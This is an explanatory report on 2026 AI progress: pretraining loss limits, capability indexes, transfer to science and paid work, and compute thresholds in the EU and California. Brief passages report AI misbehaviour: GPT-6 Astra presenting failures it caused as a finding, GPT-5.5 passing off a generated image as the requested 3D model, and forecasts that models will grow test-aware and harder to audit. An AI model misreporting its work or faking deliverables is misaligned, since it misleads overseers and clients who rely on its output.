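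Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure and to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At a loss of 0.69, a model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a coin toss. Pachocki also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

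A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because it also accounts for better algorithms. These let a company build a stronger model while staying under a compute limit, but the stronger model would still have a lower loss. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is exactly the right measure.

Companies would first have to make their figures comparable, which is difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A second company's model divides the same file into 1,250 tokens and has a loss of 0.75 per token, for a total of about 938. The second model has a lower loss per token, although it predicted the file slightly worse. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses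 many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Developers can calculate a loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens by dividing the total loss by the length of the file in bytes. The AI company Magic did this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, using unseen solutions to mathematics problems, and plotted the results against compute. With Magic's own training method, the loss fell from 0.89 bits per byte at about 10^21 FLOP to 0.77, 0.65 and then 0.59 with each tenfold increase in compute.

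Magic's results fit the scaling laws for a single training method, but the same amount of compute produced very different losses at different companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, reached a loss of 0.68, and Magic calculates that DeepSeek used 127 times as much compute as Magic would need to match it. The factor for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is 15. These factors apply to mathematical text, so they may overstate Magic's advantage elsewhere if Magic trained more heavily on mathematics.

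The choice of text causes a similar problem for OpenAI's figures. A developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different data. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured loss on 546 kinds of English text and code instead of assuming that results for one kind carry over to the rest. A shared limit would need a similarly wide sample, and companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

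OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on its own private code, so their losses can't be compared directly. According to oaoage, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Comparing slopes also requires care, because loss per token has less room to fall in a model that uses smaller tokens. Mowshowitz thinks figures that are comparable only within one company's models are fine to start with, since the change from one model to the next matters most at first.

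Kaplan's main objection to the proposal would remain even with better measurements. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan fears that companies held back by such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that these companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

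Anthropic would instead track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's wording is compatible with this, because it includes "other measurements" as well as perplexity. The two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as it had since 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimated this in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, by fitting two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the February break and about 0.156 a year after it. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation.

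Loss would take four and a half years to fall from 0.8 to 0.70 at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. The new rate is uncertain because it is based on less than a year of data. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between fourfold and tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

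Steady growth in compute is unlikely to have produced such a fall. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fivefold growth in compute cuts the reducible loss by 22% a year. That would lower the total loss by 0.156 only if the reducible loss were about 0.7, nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's loss at the start of 2026. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 13% of its total. Loss on code may follow a different formula, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI increased its pretraining compute much faster than usual, improved its methods, or both.

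Some people take the acceleration as a sign that AI progress as a whole is speeding up. Mowshowitz says the figures increase confidence that capabilities are improving faster and will keep doing so. One possible cause is that AI systems are helping with the research. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation and criticises METR for omitting it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using the large stock of compute it had built up in the meantime. The first result was a model internally named Spud, which OpenAI finished around March 2026. Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to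 fruition together.

The timing allows for another large training run. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but argues that any more exciting one has to be more convincing.

If delayed work explains the fast decline, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to late 2026, when it was 0.8. The fast decline should end once the company has used up the delayed work, but it could continue if AI-assisted research is the cause.

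Anthropic's curve is a partial check on the backlog explanation, because Anthropic seems to have had no comparable pause. After Kaplan published the figures, METR noted that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's view that OpenAI's earlier results were unusually poor. But METR also found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a change at Anthropic.

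Part of the pattern could also come from the measurements. Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but reports another concern, that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokens are larger on average and therefore harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain why loss stayed almost flat from GPT-4o to o3.

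### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement should also show up in measures of capability. METR found no matching acceleration in either Epoch AI's index, the ECI, or its own, the MCI. The best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025, for GPT-5.2 Pro, to 174 eleven months later, a rate of about 21 points a year compared with 14 previously. Even if this acceleration is real, it is far smaller than the one in loss.

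Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. As Techkoll describes their idea, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Improving either ability can raise benchmark scores, because both indexes let models write as much as they need. In their account, OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities to different degrees over time.

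As a hypothetical example, suppose that better use of output added 12 points to OpenAI's score in 2025 and better pretraining added two, and that these contributions were reversed in 2026. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, but the loss curve would show a sudden acceleration in 2026.

Developers could test the hypothesis by limiting every model to short answers. If the hypothesis is right, progress should then look slow until early 2026 and speed up afterwards. Without such a test, another possible explanation is that equal falls in loss do not bring equal gains in capability. Loss could then fall seven times as fast without capability rising even twice as fast.

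### The accelerations of 2024 and 2025

Two years earlier, by contrast, capability growth sped up while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

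Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve only to results up to a certain date and used it to predict results over the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test. Predicting unseen results well is better evidence for a curve than passing close to the results used to draw it.

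Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Across those three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

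Pretraining can't account for this acceleration at OpenAI. Mowshowitz infers from the loss figures that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI can't break down those causes further, because developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute and introduced written reasoning within the same few months.

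The acceleration was also less widespread than a chart of the industry's best models suggests. In nostalgebraist's breakdown of the ECI, only OpenAI sped up in 2024, and Anthropic followed in late 2025. OpenAI's models improved so quickly that they held most of the records for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, so once both had, Anthropic's were again improving faster, and they caught up.

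Each company's rate of progress doubled only once, but people who look only at the industry's records may conclude that AI progress doubled in speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist also notes that nobody credited coding agents for the doubling at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

In Kaplan's figures, the Sonnet models' scores rose by ten points between mid-2024 and early 2025 with almost no change in loss. Anthropic was therefore already making large gains after pretraining months before its pace doubled, which makes it harder to attribute the doubling to a late start on large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist could still be right if the company sharply increased the scale of reinforcement learning later in 2025, but the published figures don't show when it did so.

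A larger base model may also have contributed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart of Anthropic's index from METR's assessment of the company. The score in that chart had recently been rising by 29 points a year. dprkay suggests that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. Scores then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before.

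A one-time jump can look like a faster trend when there are few data points. If a score normally rises by 15 points a year and a larger model adds 10 points once, the gain that year is 25. Someone who compared only the start and end of the year would see progress 1.7 times as fast as usual, even though the gain might return to 15 points the next year. METR argued that a jump alone does not fit Anthropic's results. dprkay agrees that the slope probably changed too, which would be consistent with some help from AI in the research.

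WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with these restrictions, which may explain the result. Epoch AI may also have had too little data to detect a change reliably, since WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

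The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

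## Whether gains on tests carry over to AI as a whole

If the gains in programming and mathematics carried over fully, models would improve at a similar pace in unrelated work, including work that no program can grade. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that much of the gain carried over, but that the pace of improvement varied widely from one kind of work to another.

### General-purpose models in specialist fields

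Until recently, protein design relied on specialised models such as RFdiffusion, a widely used neural network that generates protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In November 2026, general-purpose language models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. One task was to design a small protein that would bind to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed two ways the proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would make those fits work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

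OpenAI's partner Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 small binding proteins for five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but that was a separate experiment, so the two rates can't be compared fairly. GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. More than half of the successes were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). In a second round, the models redesigned the target-binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

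OpenAI also compared its models with specialised tools in computer tests. On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing a protein around a given structural part, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On docking, or predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised some of the answers. Still, a language model competed with specialised tools on several of their own tests, which AlphaGo Zero could never have done outside board games, and this is strong evidence that gains on tests carry over.

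General-purpose models can now do most self-contained calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 research problems with unpublished answers from experts in many areas. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem requires finding a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional model of spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

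GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. Without the internet, it and Claude Opus 5.5 both still scored 92%, which suggests they have memorised much of the literature.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they extend known results with known techniques. Physicists also have to construct theories and choose questions before they can turn those questions into calculations with checkable answers. As of October 2026, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field the next month.

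Scores are lower when researchers grade more than the final number. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows from changed theoretical assumptions. It marked each step against a rubric. The models completed 49% to 68% of the derivations and, without tools or references, 19% to 74% of the modified problems. Most of the models did better with tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Differences in models and problems may explain part of the gap with *TheoPhysEval*. The marking may explain another part, because a faulty argument can still lead to the right number.

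In mathematics, AI's gains extend beyond exercises to open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Djbinder therefore found no support for the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may take a clever search but no deep argument.

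In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI put the total cost of finding its results on a later set of problems at about $2,000, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

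Counts of newly solved problems can include old solutions. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier and nobody had connected the proof with the list. This is less likely to affect the 100 most-discussed problems, because many people follow their status.

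One family of models is now useful for work on proteins, physics and pure mathematics, which have little in common for the people who study them. But all three have a large written literature, calculations that a program can run, and results that somebody can eventually check.

### The common factor across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904, and explained it with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every kind of mental work. AI researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted average of scores that captures the most variation between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one such average captured nearly 80% of the variation on a set of standard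 benchmarks. The ECI describes each model with one number, so it relies on the same pattern.

If a single ability produces these correlations, whatever raises scores in mathematics should also improve performance on other tasks, including ones that nobody has tested. We could then infer progress in AI from progress in machine learning with much more confidence. But the correlations could also have other causes.

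Most datasets combine models from several years, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the model's release date and is the same for every benchmark, with a variance of 4. The other part is specific to the benchmark and unrelated to the rest, with a variance of 1. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then:

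4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

Among models released on the same day, the part of the score that depends on release date is identical, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. Improving such a model's mathematics would not improve its other skills, even though the full dataset seems to show a strong general factor. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older.

Godfrey Thomson pointed out another possibility in 1916, in reply to Spearman. If each test draws on a large sample of separate skills, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate even if there is no general ability. Language-model developers add training material for many skills at once, which could also produce correlated scores without a general ability.

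The choice of benchmarks can make the factor look even stronger. Researchers prefer tests that are easy to grade and that distinguish between current models. A task on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything, so it contributes nothing to the analysis, although it may reveal the most important weakness. Designers may also choose subjects because AI shows promise in them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and alignment research. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to follow the fields where frontier models will matter most. That choice is sensible for comparing leading models, but a high average on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model would do in the fields it omits.

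One way to check for a general factor is to compare models of about the same age. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. If these points are the same size as those on the main index, which rises by about 14 a year, Astra's six-point gap between subjects equals about five months of progress. Differences across the tested fields are therefore small, but much larger ones appear in work that benchmarks seldom cover.

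### Uneven profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to cover the whole range of human thinking. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas, each worth 10% of the score. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on about a century of psychological testing.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Mathematics rose from four points to the full ten, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from zero to seven, but storing new long-term memories stayed at zero and mental speed stayed at three. GPT-5 also got the full ten points in reading and writing. These results describe the systems of 2023 and 2025, and newer models would probably do better in several areas, but the scores still show which gaps closed first.

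An average can hide a gap of this kind. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%, but if the tenth were memory, it could not retain what it learned about a job from one week to the next. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati therefore proposed a score that falls when a system's abilities are uneven, which lowers GPT-5's result from 57% to about 24%. The fairer figure depends on how the system is used. A company can ask a model for proofs and give the rest of the work to people, but a system that has to run a project alone is limited by the weakest skill the project requires.

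ARC-AGI used to be the best-known example of a weakness in reasoning. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the best models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

This result counts heavily against Chollet's 2019 judgement that deep learning copes only with small variations on familiar tasks. The models may have trained on many similar games before the test, since a developer can generate thousands of them once the format is public. But the models still have to work out the rules of each new game as they play, which they could not do with only a stored table of answers.

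Models have made similar progress in longer games, but they still trail top human players at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen tested models on it for Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at base difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

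The game is nearly ten years old, and the models' training data probably included a lot about it, so Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel from 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Its skill therefore carries over to a newer game, but it still plays far worse than the best people.

Mowshowitz reports that the writer and business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very broad but uneven. Mowshowitz adds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, although it scores five points higher on the ECI. A better model has little room to improve on everyday tasks that an earlier model already does well, such as writing a letter of complaint, so the difference appears only in harder work.

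### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do such harder work to a client's standard. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

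Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in a 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the benchmark's projects, or 15.8%. The best agent at the benchmark's release, less than eight months earlier, had succeeded on six. Better models were only part of the reason, because the testers also gave the newer models a larger budget and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out.

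Among these projects, models succeed about as often, or slightly more often, on those that took professionals longer. METR's time horizon, however, is based on the assumption that success rates fall as tasks get longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. An architect or a composer therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to estimate how much of their work a model could do.

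The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models and then tested on newer ones. The AI judge ranked the models about right but passed too many projects from the newest ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of those projects shows how this can happen. The client had asked for a picture of a 3D model of a bathroom, but GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the design file in the right program and inspect the model, which is difficult for current agents.

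This weakness also affects training. A developer who used such a judge to score practice attempts would reward convincing fakes, so reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to bathroom design than to arithmetic. Models are getting better at using computers, though. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work in ordinary desktop programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

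A high score on the freelance projects would still not mean that AI could automate whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed this index and two others and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Most jobs also involve finding out what needs doing.

Epoch AI tried to include more of that context by testing models on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

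A manager would still send back a result that meets 65% of the requirements, and the missing 35% may be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clear.

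*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI's staff set both the tasks and the standard. But like the freelance index, the result shows that a model can hold the record on a general index and still fail most work that requires its own judgement.

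### Judging safety research

Researchers have also tested judgement separately from the rest of a project. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

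With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Even the best result in August was therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and the November scores do not show that models became worse. The gap between models and people is better supported, because a judge who was right 77% of the time would seldom score below 68%.

The task requires only reading and making a decision, without physical action, vision or unfamiliar software. Yet models that can solve famous mathematical problems score close to chance on it. If progress in machine learning were an even improvement in one general ability, the newer models should have done noticeably better than the old ones, but they did not.

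One likely reason is that nobody has a large, reliable set of answers to learn from. A proof is right or wrong, but it may take years of work to find out how valuable a research proposal is. Even people match the expert labels only about three-quarters of the time.

### Robots and physical work

The largest known gap remains in physical tasks. Robots failed at nearly nine in ten household tasks in the 2025 results mentioned earlier. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in parts of several cities, but they rely on specialised systems, and their operators choose where they drive.

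Language models help with some parts of robotics. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of people without robotics experience had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. When Anthropic repeated the tasks in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team from the year before. However, most of that work was connecting to the robot and writing software for it, and the dog could already walk. Folding laundry or loading a dishwasher also requires fine control of hands and constant adjustment to objects that bend, slip and break.

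Robots also have far less practice to learn from than language models do. A person who reads 250 words a minute reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour and would need 750 million hours to read Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 16 hours a day, collects 5.8 million hours of experience a year and would take nearly 130 years to match that total. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because an hour of reading and an hour of housework teach different things. Developers can speed up practice with simulations, but these do not exactly reproduce how real objects behave, such as how a towel folds.

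### What separates fast fields from slow ones

AI tends to progress fastest in fields with checkable answers, plentiful data and work done entirely on a computer. Mathematics has all three, so AI's success there can't show which matters most. Fields with only some of them are more informative.

Progress in graphic design has been slower than in mathematics, even though the work is digital and the internet contains billions of examples. No program can reliably predict whether a client would accept a design. AI has shown no clear progress in judging research proposals, which is also digital and consists entirely of text. Being digital is evidently not enough for a task to see fast progress. The contrast with mathematics suggests that checkable answers matter most, because they let developers run reinforcement learning on a large scale.

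Protein design is an in-between case. Models can learn from the many known structures in databases, but the final check on a design is a laboratory test. OpenAI could test 322 designs in one round, whereas a program can check millions of arithmetic answers in a day. Models can still learn from the laboratory results, but more slowly.

Checkable answers make fast progress possible, but developers still have to decide that a skill is worth training. The best model of 2025 read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, even though the conditions for fast learning are ideal, since a program can draw any number of clock faces and label each with the correct time. The most likely explanation is that developers had not tried very hard, because few customers pay for clock reading.

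Progress that depends on such decisions is different from an ability that carries over to other tasks by itself. The jump on the freelance projects is evidence that some ability does carry over, because few developers are likely to have trained their models specifically on cadastral plans or engagement rings. The results on research judgement are evidence that this carry-over has limits.

### How long the gaps last

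Past gaps between AI and people have often closed, and on some tests they have closed faster each time. The ARC-AGI series is a good example because its designers built each new version to be hard for the AI systems of the day but solvable by people.

| Version | Released | Model that scored about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | 5 years |
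| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by October 2026 | 7 months at most |

Developers gave far more attention to the later versions, and some methods that worked on one version may have helped with the next. So the shrinking delay reflects effort as well as ability, but it is still a reason not to treat any one failure as a permanent limit.

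The first two well-separated results for freelance work allow a rough projection. The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 (a 2.5% success rate) to about 1 to 5.3 (15.8%) in just under eight months, a factor of 7.3. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would match professionals on half of the projects by early 2027 and on 90% by autumn 2027. However, two points can't establish a trend, and improved test conditions contributed to the rise. If those conditions caused half of the increase in the odds, measured on a logarithmic scale, reaching 50% would take about twice as long, until around the middle of 2027.

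Office work is being automated one task at a time. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now uses AI for that task. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher forecast when AI would manage several parts of the researcher's job, including copying an article from Google Docs to two websites with its footnotes intact. *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives this a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Most people find copying an article much easier than advanced mathematics, yet the researcher expected AI to manage it later than the mathematical results it achieved in 2026.

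Some gaps have not closed enough for anyone to measure the delay. The test of research judgement is only four months old. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, though models can now partly work around this by keeping notes in files. Housework has the longest delay. Robots still cannot reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, 29 years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

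## How laws, the press and the public use compute and machine learning as signs of AI progress

Lawmakers have to decide which AI models to regulate before anyone can test them in offices, laboratories or homes. Two important laws therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Journalists and the public also rely on simple signs of progress, such as a chart of a single trend or the word "AI".

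### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The rules apply to any model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

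That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the law adds a compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 111*, an explanatory note to the Act, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its benchmark results or its number of business users.

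The Commission's guidelines use compute to help decide which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train by OpenAI's estimate, so it would meet the compute condition but not the one about language and images. European regulators therefore don't treat compute as a measure of how general a model is, though they use it to judge how advanced a general-purpose model is.

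The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU had amended the Act in May, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The amended law keeps the threshold at 10^25, according to the online copy in *AI Act Documents*.

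California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each such model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same compute threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

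The two thresholds divide well-known models differently.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Probably | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

### Whether thresholds work as a first filter

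Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute tracks capability and risk better than any other number available early on. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, but the model can be benchmarked only afterwards. Compute is also easy to count, and outsiders can verify it. Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, add that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

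Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and to decide on safety measures only after testing those models. They did not claim that compute measures risk accurately. Medical screening is similar. Many false alarms are acceptable in a screening test if doctors follow it with a better test, but a patient it misses may never get the second one. When a compute threshold catches harmless models, their developers mostly lose time and have to do extra paperwork, which is much less serious than missing a dangerous model.

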